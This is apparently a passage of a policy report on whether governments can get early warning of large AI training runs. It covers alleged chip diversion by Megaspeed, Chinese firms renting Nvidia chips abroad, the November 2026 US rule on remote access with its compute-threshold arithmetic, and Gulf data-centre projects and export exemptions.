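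The more serious allegation is that Megaspeed sent chips to China. US officials visited Speedmatrix's data centre in September 2024 and found some chips still in boxes, which made them suspect the chips were going elsewhere. They had no conclusive evidence, according to UDN's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國*, a Chinese-language summary of a New York Times report. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on the Entity List. The listing shows the department's concern but does not prove that anyone smuggled chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips, and Nvidia's own review in 2025 found no diversion.

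Separate records describe AI servers in Shanghai owned by companies linked to relatives of Megaspeed's former head. Saha reports in *Alice Huang-linked firms reportedly raised financing against $270 million in AI servers* that one lease covered 1,024 processors with a combined speed of 989 petaflops, or 989 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Per chip, that is almost exactly the speed of Nvidia's H100. But the H800, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, was just as fast on this measure, and the records do not show how the servers entered the country.

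The business was still growing in late 2026. A Malaysian data centre called A201 will open in 2027 and is expected to serve a large Chinese technology company, according to a New York Times report cited in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*.

### Who knew before the journalists

Cloud providers may have known about some customers long before newspapers reported on them. Indosat had a customer before it bought its chips, and Amazon had sales teams for Chinese clients. American law generally bars providers from volunteering customer records to the government, so their public silence is weak evidence of what they knew.

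Officials can also know about a case without publicising it. In November 2026 the Justice and Commerce departments disclosed that they had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after what they called proactive monitoring for chip diversion. Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed in June, according to dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*. The investigation therefore began at least nine months before the New York Times reported it in October 2025. Datasection says the Commerce Department approved its use of the chips, though that doesn't establish whether officials knew about Tencent.

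None of this information had to come from an American cloud provider. In the INF, Tencent and Megaspeed cases, the companies renting out the chips were Indonesian, Japanese and Singaporean, and the American companies involved were suppliers. Aivres was especially well placed to give a warning, but a duty on cloud providers alone would not have covered it. It reportedly knew who was buying the racks and which Chinese company would use them before Indosat had installed anything.

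Tracking chips is a poor substitute for monitoring training runs, because customs records and inspections can show that a company has thousands of chips in Malaysia but not what its customers do with them. The tracking itself can also fail. After Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months, the New York Times reported. Nvidia has argued that the Commerce Department gave it permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

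Resellers can also obscure who is using the chips. The AWS account that Shenzhen University used could be in Yunda Technology's name, and a contract that served Tencent could be in NowNaw's. A rule requiring checks on the end user would help only if the intermediary answered honestly or the operator investigated further.

### Do Chinese firms avoid American data centres?

Chinese firms often rent chips in third countries. Tan, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, writes that they most likely prefer to do so because they know the US government has more legal and practical power to collect intelligence inside the United States. If so, the customers with the most to hide are the most likely to leave American providers, which can then monitor only the customers who don't mind it.

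Tan gives no source for the motive, and he acknowledges that much less is known about Chinese rentals inside the United States. The documented cases partly fit his explanation. Alibaba and Tencent made some of the largest known deals with operators outside the United States, and Tencent reportedly used an intermediary to protect information about its deal.

But two people with knowledge of the arrangement told Gardizy, in *China's Nvidia Loophole*, that ByteDance was renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle for use inside the United States. State-owned China Telecom sought a similar deal with other providers. Tencent's reported use of a cluster in Sydney is also an odd choice for a company whose main worry is American intelligence, since Australia is one of Washington's closest intelligence partners.

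Chinese firms that move their computing to another country may still use American providers. Osawa and Holmes found, in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips*, that both companies offered Chinese firms Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. A Chinese firm that feared American surveillance powers over those companies would have to avoid American operators everywhere. Nobody has published figures showing whether Chinese firms choose non-American operators in places where both are available.

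A data-centre operator in Singapore told the Financial Times that Chinese developers rent in South-East Asia because they need the best chips and the arrangement is legal. Chinese companies also use the region's data centres to serve customers outside China. Fear of losing access to chips may be another reason, although Tencent still faces that risk when it rents from Datasection, a Japanese company that can end the contracts if American rules change.

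Rentals in third countries are also easier to document than rentals in the United States, so they may look more dominant than they are. Chips that enter Malaysia appear in customs data, and Malaysian and Singaporean companies file records that journalists can obtain. When Oracle installs chips in an American data centre and rents them to ByteDance, no third country records an import.

Tan's explanation is plausible but unproven. American cloud providers had little to report about the Megaspeed and Datasection clusters, whatever the customers' motives. The motive matters more for predicting the effect of a reporting duty. If Chinese firms go abroad to find available chips, customers like ByteDance might accept being reported and stay with Oracle. If they go abroad to avoid American intelligence, the duty would drive those customers away too. Tan notes that Chinese customers in South-East Asia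 have signed five- to seven-year contracts, so any who left would probably not return soon.

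## The November 2026 US rule on remote access

When Tencent and Alibaba rented chips abroad, US export controls clearly applied to shipping an advanced chip but not to using one over a network. On 19 November 2026 the US government extended the controls to remote access, which means using a chip without possessing it. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, is an interim final rule. It took effect on publication, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027 and BIS can still change it.

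The rule gives the US government power over data centres that no American company owns, because it applies to the chips wherever they are. It is much less useful for finding out what AI models anyone is training.

### Who needs a licence

The main provision is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. It requires a BIS licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre that the sender knows will give restricted companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. There are 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

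The licence requirement covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. According to the law firm WilmerHale's alert *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it applies to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, even a data-centre operator that had no part in importing it. American operators abroad are not exempt, so Indosat in Jakarta is in the same position as Microsoft would be if Microsoft rented chips in Malaysia to a Chinese company.

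If an operator buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, which can require a licence even though the hardware hasn't moved. Exporters must warn buyers about this at the time of sale, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they must stop providing that service or "face future export restrictions" (the rule, quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift. The practical threat to operators is probably being unable to buy the next generation of chips.

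The rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a restricted company, including through an intermediary. It would apply to a Singaporean start-up with no Chinese owners that rented chips to train a model for Alibaba. WilmerHale reads the rule as also covering a permitted customer who provides AI models to a company in an embargoed country. On that reading, a chip exporter may have to ask about the customers of its customers' customers, and it is unclear how far down that chain the exporter could reliably check.

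**Recommender systems.** A rental needs no licence if the customer uses the chips only for a commercial recommender system, which chooses the products or videos a user sees. The exporter must still file a notice with BIS. The exception doesn't cover systems that generate new content. Applying the exception also requires knowing what the customer runs, which a cloud provider usually can't check, so a company could rent chips for a recommender and also use them to train a language model.

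The exporter needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, but it can't avoid the requirement by not asking. WilmerHale reads the rule as presuming knowledge of a violation if a foreign data centre refuses, or is unable, to provide enough information about its customers. National Law Review describes the same refusal only as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before proceeding. The difference could matter in a prosecution. On either reading, a data centre that wants chips has a strong commercial reason to tell its supplier who its customers are.

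### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The threshold is 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the measure of a chip's speed that BIS uses in export controls. For the chips discussed here, it can be worked out as

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number.

An A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992. That is just above 4,800, the threshold for the strictest category of the 2023 controls (Mondaq, *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment*, 2023). An H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Its speed doubles with 8-bit numbers, but each number has half as many bits, so the TPP stays the same. TPP therefore avoids the ambiguity about precision in the 2023 executive order's speed condition.

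Dividing 12 million by 15,800 gives about 760 H100s, close to the 750 that TechCrunch reported. In 16-bit operations, the threshold is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ a second. At 40 per cent utilisation, a customer exactly at the threshold would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in

10²⁵ ÷ (0.4 × 7.5 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 386 days. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than ten years. In 90 days the customer could use 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is ten times the training compute of Falcon 40B but only about 60 per cent of Falcon 180B's.

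| Cluster | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B: 384 A100s | 1.9 million | 0.16 |
| Falcon 180B in June 2023: 3,136 A100s | 15.7 million | 1.3 |
| Falcon 180B, largest cluster: 4,096 A100s | 20.4 million | 1.7 |
| INF Tech in Jakarta: 2,304 Blackwell chips | 92 million | 7.7 |
| Hypothetical Middle Eastern firm: 32,500 H100s | 514 million | 43 |

The threshold is low compared with earlier ones. The speed condition in the 2023 order was 133 times higher. According to WilmerHale, an earlier export rule would have let companies ship more than twice the new threshold's computing power without a licence, as a low-volume order.

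TPP measures how fast a cluster could run rather than how much work it does, and the threshold has no minimum rental period. A Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for a weekend is therefore above the threshold, while one that rents 700 for two years is below it, even though the second company could use more than 300 times as much compute. At 40 per cent utilisation, the two-year rental would provide about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for a competent developer to train a model with several times the compute used for Falcon 180B.

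The rule makes it harder to split a large rental among several sites. It adds up restricted companies' access across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A developer spreading one training run over ten sites with 700 H100s each would have to connect them in much this way, so they would probably count as one. It could still use ten unconnected sites to run separate experiments or serve finished models. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to restricted companies from the rest.

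### Why the Abu Dhabi institute would not need a licence

The rule would not have covered the Technology Innovation Institute's June 2023 cluster, because the institute belongs to the Abu Dhabi government and the United Arab Emirates is not under a US arms embargo. The cluster would have been above the threshold if the institute had been Chinese and its chips had been abroad. Without an embargo, the number of chips makes no difference, so a data centre could rent the hypothetical firm its 32,500 H100s, 43 times the threshold amount, without a licence under section 744.24.

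An Emirati developer would trigger the control if its ultimate parent were Chinese, or if it used the chips for a Chinese company above the threshold. A Chinese investor with a minority stake would not normally be an ultimate parent. But BIS expects exporters to record whether restricted parties directly or indirectly own or control a data centre's customers, so such a stake might appear in an exporter's files without leading to a licence application.

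The case is harder under WilmerHale's wider reading if the Emirati firm trains a model for its own use and months later sells Chinese companies access to it. The training run was the firm's own and nobody had to report it, but the chips that run the model for Chinese customers are arguably being used on those customers' behalf. If that use exceeds 12 million TPP, the data centre might need a licence to serve the model.

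Chip shipments to the Emirates fall under separate licences, which depend on where the hardware goes rather than on which developer later rents it.

### Who learns what

The data centre operator learns the most. To satisfy its suppliers, it has to find out who owns its customers and whether they are acting for somebody else. In a case like the reported Tencent deal, it could no longer stop its inquiry at NowNaw, the Tokyo intermediary. The operator can also see how many chips each customer uses and for how long, but the rule does not require it to estimate the size of a training run.

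A chip exporter, such as the server maker Aivres, must now obtain and keep records of a foreign data centre's checks on its customers, even though the exporter never deals with those customers. It receives this information mainly when it sells hardware, so it may know who planned to use a cluster in January but not who is using it in June. It also has no reason to ask an acceptable customer what it is training.

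BIS learns about restricted customers mainly from licence applications. Applications could arrive before a data centre has installed its chips, early enough to influence the project. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule on chip sales to China, already requires applicants to list certain remote users. Licence applications under section 744.24 could similarly show BIS who wants large amounts of computing power and where. Most records of acceptable customers stay with the exporter unless BIS asks for them.

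The rule also gives BIS regular reports on some shipments. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports each month. According to National Law Review, the reports must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. If Amazon installed 32,500 H100s in Malaysia, BIS would learn of the delivery by the beginning of the following month, but not necessarily that Amazon had rented the chips to a firm in Abu Dhabi.

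### Data centres inside the United States

The rule almost certainly does not cover data centres inside the United States, although Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes it as applying to any data centre, anywhere. The rule applies to exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, and US export regulations define an in-country transfer as a change of use or user within the same foreign country. Nvidia does none of these when it delivers chips to an Oracle data centre in Texas.

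The law firms' descriptions fit this reading. WilmerHale describes hardware sent "to any foreign country", and Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes a control on operators of chips at "non-U.S. data centers". BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

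Section 744.24 therefore does not stop ByteDance's reported rental from Oracle inside the United States. This is odd if the aim is to deny China computing power, since a company that loses access to chips in Malaysia could try to rent the same kind in Virginia. It makes more sense if the aim is to monitor Chinese AI development, because American agencies have more power to collect information at home. But there is no sign that the government left out domestic data centres for this reason. The simpler explanation is that export law mostly concerns things that leave the country.

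### How a licence differs from a report

The 2024 proposal and the 2026 rule would have given officials very different information about the same rental. Under the 2024 proposal, a provider would have described the training run, whether the customer came from China or France. Under section 744.24 of the 2026 rule, whether the data centre needs a licence depends on who the customer is and how much computing power it can use. The customer's purpose matters only in the case of recommender systems.

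This means BIS could receive an application for a Chinese bank that rents 1,000 H100s to run a customer-service chatbot, and none for an Emirati laboratory that trains one of the world's best models. A licence may also cover years of work, so officials might know that Alibaba has 30,000 chips in Malaysia without knowing whether it is using them this month to train a new model or serve an old one.

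The licence is a much stronger way to stop a project than the 2024 proposal, which would not have let officials bar a customer merely for training a large model. Under the 2026 rule, the supplier or operator has to get permission first, and BIS can refuse it. The rule also gives the government jurisdiction over foreign operators that no duty on American cloud companies would have covered. Of the six conditions for early warning, the rule does most to meet those about jurisdiction and the ability to act, but it does almost nothing to help anyone recognise a training run.

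### How the United States got to this rule

In October 2023 BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The law firm Sheppard's commentary *BIS Buys A New Toaster* (2026) explains that the restriction did not expressly cover renting out the chips' computing power. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export regulations, because the provider did not ship anything to the user. Data centres in South-East Asia grew by selling that service to Chinese companies.

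The Biden administration tried a broader approach in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers, limited how much computing power many of them could receive, and added a control on the parameters of some advanced models. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce it. The November 2026 rule formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule.

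The AI Diffusion Rule had one advantage over its successor for early warning. Its worldwide licensing would have given BIS information about large clusters in countries with no connection to China. The rule would have applied to an Emirati developer's suppliers, for example. But it dealt with where computing power was located, so BIS would still have needed another source to find out what a customer was training.

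When BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, it warned companies that supplying chips to cloud providers that train models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The 2026 licence requirement applies even when there is no sign of a military purpose.

BIS now also claims that some earlier rentals were illegal. WilmerHale cites BIS's example of a Chinese company that was the exclusive or main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of the total compute. BIS says exporters who broke the older requirement should disclose their violations themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deals "contestable", and Sheppard expects them to surprise many companies in the region. The claims are also hard to reconcile with guidance of 31 May 2026, in which BIS (2026) did not require bona fide data-centre operators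 who were otherwise following the regulations to stop their activities.

These disclosures could be more informative than the new licences. A company that wants leniency has a reason to explain who rented its chips, through whom, and for how long, though it also has a reason to say nothing if it thinks BIS would lose in court.

Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority. The Remote Access Security Act, introduced in 2025 by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026. According to WilmerHale, it had not become law by 18 November, and it will lapse unless Congress completes work on it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. Because the bill covers access itself, it could also apply to rentals inside the United States.

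BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. WilmerHale therefore doubts that existing law supports every part of the November rule. The doubt seems weakest for new shipments, since BIS has long restricted exports based on how the buyer will use them. It is more serious for chips that a foreign company bought years ago and now wants to rent out.

### Cutting customers off or watching them

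Supporters of the restriction point to how much computing power China gains by renting. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's total AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. If China lost that quarter, it would have to expand its remaining capacity by a third to make up the difference. Singh also mentions a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that four Chinese companies including DeepSeek had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If true, this would suggest that foreign hardware matters for China's best models, though it wouldn't show whether the companies rented the chips or got them through smuggling.

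The argument for keeping Chinese customers is the one Egan and Heim made in 2023 against a blanket ban on rentals, that the United States would lose its ability to monitor those customers' computing. Nvidia lobbied against the rule and argued that it would backfire, according to a Gizmodo report cited in The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), but Nvidia sells the chips and so had an interest in the result.

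Sheppard also argues that Chinese companies had less reason to smuggle chips into China while they could apparently rent them lawfully, and that closing the lawful route makes smuggled chips more valuable. Once a chip is inside China, no foreign data centre has a record of its use.

The argument that remote access let the US government observe Chinese AI development was weaker in practice than in principle. American providers had no duty to report Chinese training runs and little freedom to volunteer the information, and many of the operators were not American. The government was not receiving reports that it could now lose. It may lose some intelligence, since it could use Section 702 against known targets, but the value of that intelligence is not public.

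A licence could serve both purposes. BIS will review applications case by case, and it could allow a rental on condition that the data centre reports each large training run and cuts the customer off if asked. Officials would then have more information than they had before the rule, but the customer would get to use the chips. If BIS refuses nearly every application, it will learn which companies wanted chips but not what they do instead. Conditional licences look better for a government mainly worried about being surprised, while one that mainly wants China to have less computing power may accept the loss of information.

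### Enforcement and first reactions

Exporters and data centres must now make checks that will cover much of the daily monitoring, but BIS still has to review licences for five more countries, decide which Chinese customers to allow, process the monthly reports and find companies that lie. A data centre in Malaysia can change its main customer in an afternoon, and BIS may not hear about it until the next request for chips.

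Commerce has been slow to act on Megaspeed. US officials found chips still in boxes at a Megaspeed data centre in September 2024. When the new rule came out 26 months later, Commerce had still not put the company on the Entity List, and Singh reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick faced criticism for this. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce of acting late, and that Trump suggested Lutnick may have delayed to avoid damaging relations with China. If that was the reason, the delay was a political decision that more investigators or better monitoring would not have prevented.

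The same disagreement affected the new rule. BIS, which now has to implement the rule, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale takes the announcement as a sign that the departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all.

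Reuters reported on 12 November that Chinese companies were trying to secure capacity in overseas data centres before a rule arrived, according to The Tech Portal. After the announcement, China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised to take necessary measures. On 17 November, shares in two Malaysian data-centre companies, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, each fell by nearly 20 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*.

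Governments in the region have to decide how much to help. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore was assessing the rule's effects, and IBTimes UK reports that it had begun talks with American officials. Stan reports that the US Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. These threats give governments a reason to cooperate even if they dislike the rule.

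In the week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The Malaysian government could use those figures to see how much hardware a site has and how heavily it is used, whoever owns the site. The US government would see the figures only if Malaysia shared them.

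## Models trained outside the American clouds

Cloud reporting works only if someone other than the developer owns the chips, keeps records of who uses them, and is within reach of American law. A developer that owns its chips, or can use those of a company close to its own government, may have no such provider. Gulf states are building this kind of capacity with American help, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model in 2024 without an American cloud provider.

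### What the Gulf is building

The best-known project is Stargate UAE, a cluster near Abu Dhabi with a planned power capacity of 1 gigawatt (GW). Varghese reports in *New update on Stargate UAE* that Khazna Data Centers, part of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, is developing the cluster. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. Stargate UAE is the first phase of the UAE–US AI Campus, which is meant to hold up to 5 GW of data centres on about 26 square kilometres.

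All the data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) together used about 3 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). At full load, Stargate's 1 GW alone would use almost three times as much in a year.

The first 200 megawatts of Stargate, a fifth of the project, are almost finished, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. In late October 2026, The National still expected them to be ready that year but said it was unclear how far the work had progressed. G42 had given no confirmed dates for the rest.

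Even the first phase would be enough for a very large training run. If each of Nvidia's Blackwell chips needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers, networking and cooling, 200 MW can power some 100,000 of them. At 40 per cent of their peak speed for 16-bit numbers, they would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 10⁶ seconds,

or less than 12 days.

In March 2026, Iranian strikes damaged two AWS data centres in the UAE, and drones also attacked Amazon's facilities in Bahrain. The National cites a September Reuters report that the UAE was splitting the 5 GW campus into smaller sites protected by air defences, with some facilities underground and backup systems for electricity and cooling.

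Saudi Arabia's counterpart to G42 is Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025. That year it announced a target of 1.9 GW of capacity by 2030. Some of its sites will have American partners. AWS plans to manage clusters in its Saudi "AI Zone", and xAI agreed in November 2025 to develop a 500 MW data centre with Humain.

| Project | Builder or owner | Planned operator | Capacity |
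|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | Khazna, part of G42 | OpenAI and Oracle | First 200 MW reportedly almost finished; 1 GW planned |
| Rest of the UAE–US campus | G42 | American companies and G42 | Up to 4 GW planned, now perhaps over several sites |
| Humain | Saudi sovereign wealth fund | Humain, with AWS and xAI at some sites | 1.9 GW planned by 2030 |

The most specific figure for the American share comes from a preliminary agreement on chip imports. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would get a fifth, and American companies building data centres in the country would get the rest. If both governments keep to that split, American companies will operate most of the new computing power. But G42's share could reach 100,000 chips a year, about as many as the first phase of Stargate could hold.

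### What the operator sees and what the owner sees

Several companies can share a data centre, and each has different information about a training run. Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE are an example. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, an early 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, identifies Khazna as their main developer. Where Microsoft operates the machines, it knows which customer has which chips, for how long, and how the machines communicate. Khazna can measure electricity and heat, which could show that thousands of chips had been busy for a month but not who was using them.

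If Core42, G42's cloud business, operates the machines, it has the customer records, while the American suppliers mostly know what they sold and where it went. If the Technology Innovation Institute, which trained Falcon on AWS, trained its next model on Core42's machines instead, Amazon would learn only that the institute had stopped renting from it.

Core42 might also be reluctant to report a sensitive Emirati project to Washington. The chairman of its parent company, G42, is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who is the UAE's national security adviser and one of the officials most likely to want such a project kept secret.

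The Emirati government should know about a large new cluster long before it is switched on, because state-backed companies plan power generation, transmission and much of the demand together, as The National explains. Officials may also know what the cluster is for, since the customer could be a state body. Washington would depend on their willingness to share this information.

An American operator solves only part of the problem, because it can see a training run without reporting it. The 2024 reporting proposal did not treat American providers' foreign subsidiaries as American providers, and no later rule has required them to report an Emirati customer's training run. If Microsoft or Oracle ran the machines, the company would therefore have a useful record, but the government would not necessarily receive it.

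### Licences, security conditions and audits

Where no American company operates the chips, the US government has to get its information by attaching conditions to their sale. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of G42 and Humain, on condition that the companies met security and reporting requirements. The department did not list the requirements in its announcement, which left unclear whether the companies had to report large training runs or only account for the chips.

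The difference matters because 35,000 of these chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 33 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Officials can tell from a licence for that many chips that G42 could train a very large model, but not when it starts training one.

Earlier exports to the UAE also came with conditions. The US government reportedly approved the shipment of Nvidia H100s to a Microsoft-operated facility in late 2024, after G42 agreed to cut its ties with Chinese technology companies. A G42 representative told CSIS that the company had scrapped $1.7 billion to $2 billion worth of Chinese hardware, including Huawei equipment. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched the removal at G42's facilities.

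An inspector can check this condition by looking for Huawei servers in the building, but ownership is harder to verify. G42 said that it had sold its Chinese investments, but Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that they had gone to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company overseen by the same national security adviser as G42. G42 could therefore truthfully report a sale that changed little about who controlled the investments.

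The CSIS researchers toured one of G42's data centres. G42 and Microsoft representatives told them that its security matched normal American commercial standards, and the researchers found no evidence against this. But they questioned whether commercial standards would be enough against state-backed attackers. They also pointed out that someone can use a chip remotely without moving it, which a tour would not reveal.

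BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities. Physical inspections can establish that G42 still has its chips. To find a training run, an auditor would need the operator's records of customers, chip-hours and network traffic, and could then make much the same estimates as a cloud provider. Even so, an auditor who visited every three months could easily arrive after a 33-day run had finished.

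### The eased access of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS made it easier for some organisations in the UAE to get advanced American technology. Its final rule, published as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), kept the licence requirement for advanced AI chips but exempted three groups:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces
- G42, including its cloud company, and Core42
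- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

The exemption applies only when the final recipient and all end users are approved. Other companies can ask BIS to add them, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days. The investment company MGX is not exempt, although Varghese, in *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*, lists it among the firms that benefit. BIS promised only to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX.

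G42 and Core42 have an exemption that expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or apply again. It is unclear from the rule whether becoming American means moving headquarters, changing owners or both. The change would give the US government a stronger legal claim over the largest Emirati operator, but the machines and many of the people who run them would still be in Abu Dhabi.

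It is less clear how the rule treats the institute that made Falcon. The institute is part of an Abu Dhabi government council, so it might qualify as a government agency, but the exemption for agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or agencies' contractors and grantees. If BIS accepted the institute as an agency, it could import its own cluster without a licence. Otherwise, it could perhaps still rent from G42, because a customer who rents computing time never receives the chips.

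Under the July rule, BIS loses some information useful for early warning. A licence application describes a particular shipment, its recipient and its purpose, while an exemption requires BIS to judge the recipient only once. BIS expected to receive about 50 fewer applications a year across all the products the rule covers. That number is small, but it includes applications for some of the largest clusters outside the United States.

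### Whether the November rule added a UAE requirement

Law firms disagree about how the BIS rule on remote access, issued four months later, treats the UAE. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE, with an exception for approved recipients. But according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), a law-firm note, the UAE keeps the favourable treatment it received in July.

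In practice the second description is right, because chips for unapproved recipients in the UAE already needed a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) opens by listing the five countries that get an additional requirement, and the UAE is not among them. The July Federal Register text had already committed BIS to enforcing a licence requirement in the UAE, with nearly the same exception that Holland & Knight describes.

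The confusion probably arose because the legal basis changed. In July, the most advanced chips needed a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement, which BIS enforced only for certain destinations and companies. The November rule abolished that requirement. BIS had also just moved the UAE out of the group of countries covered by the older controls, so it had to add a separate provision to keep the licence requirement for the UAE in force. A lawyer could reasonably call the replacement new, but a company in Dubai that needed a licence in October still needed one in December.

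Legal 500 adds that BIS will presume in favour of approving these applications. The November rule did bring one new restriction to the UAE, the worldwide control on serving Chinese customers. G42 can import chips without a licence, but its exemption does not cover renting more than 12 million TPP of them to a Chinese company.

If Microsoft installs advanced chips in Malaysia without a licence, its supplier must send BIS monthly reports. The July exemption for Microsoft in the UAE has no such condition. BIS asks for less information about the UAE because it considers chips less likely to leak to China from there than from Malaysia. That makes sense for preventing smuggling, but it doesn't help officials find out what Emirati developers are training.

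### Why the Gulf states build

There is little evidence that Gulf governments are building their own data centres to escape American surveillance or the risk of being cut off. The UAE has sufficient reason to build them even without those fears. It has cheap energy, can build quickly and wants an industry to replace oil. Emirati officials told CSIS that they wanted AI to provide 20 per cent of the country's non-oil economy by 2031. One foreign official described several of the country's leaders as "true believers" in AI that could match people at most kinds of work.

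The officials accepted the security argument for American export controls but were frustrated by how the United States applied them and by the category in which it had placed the UAE. G42 also wanted 10 to 100 times as much capacity as its agreement with Microsoft provided. This suggests that the Emiratis' complaint was about getting too few chips too slowly rather than about being monitored.

The UAE's choice of partners also suggests that it is not trying to hide from the United States. It invited OpenAI and Oracle to run its flagship cluster, which uses chips that need American approval. One Emirati strategist said the country had put "all our eggs in one basket" by working with the United States.

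But these interviews are weak evidence about surveillance in particular. The UAE embassy helped arrange some of them, and an official who worried about American intelligence would have had little reason to say so to a visiting group of American security experts. The interviews also took place before June 2026, when the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models at a day's notice. The cutoff may have changed some minds in the Gulf, but it can't explain projects announced a year earlier.

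The UAE's motive for building its own clusters also matters less than Chinese firms' motives did when they chose where to rent. A cluster built for economic reasons is just as hard for Amazon to monitor as one built for secrecy. Owning the chips protects the UAE from a sudden cut-off even if it did not plan for one, because the United States could refuse to sell replacements but could not end its access by closing a cloud account.

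### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou backed by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released its V3 language model in December 2024. Its technical report gave enough detail to reconstruct the training run. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb for training compute, the main run took

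6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

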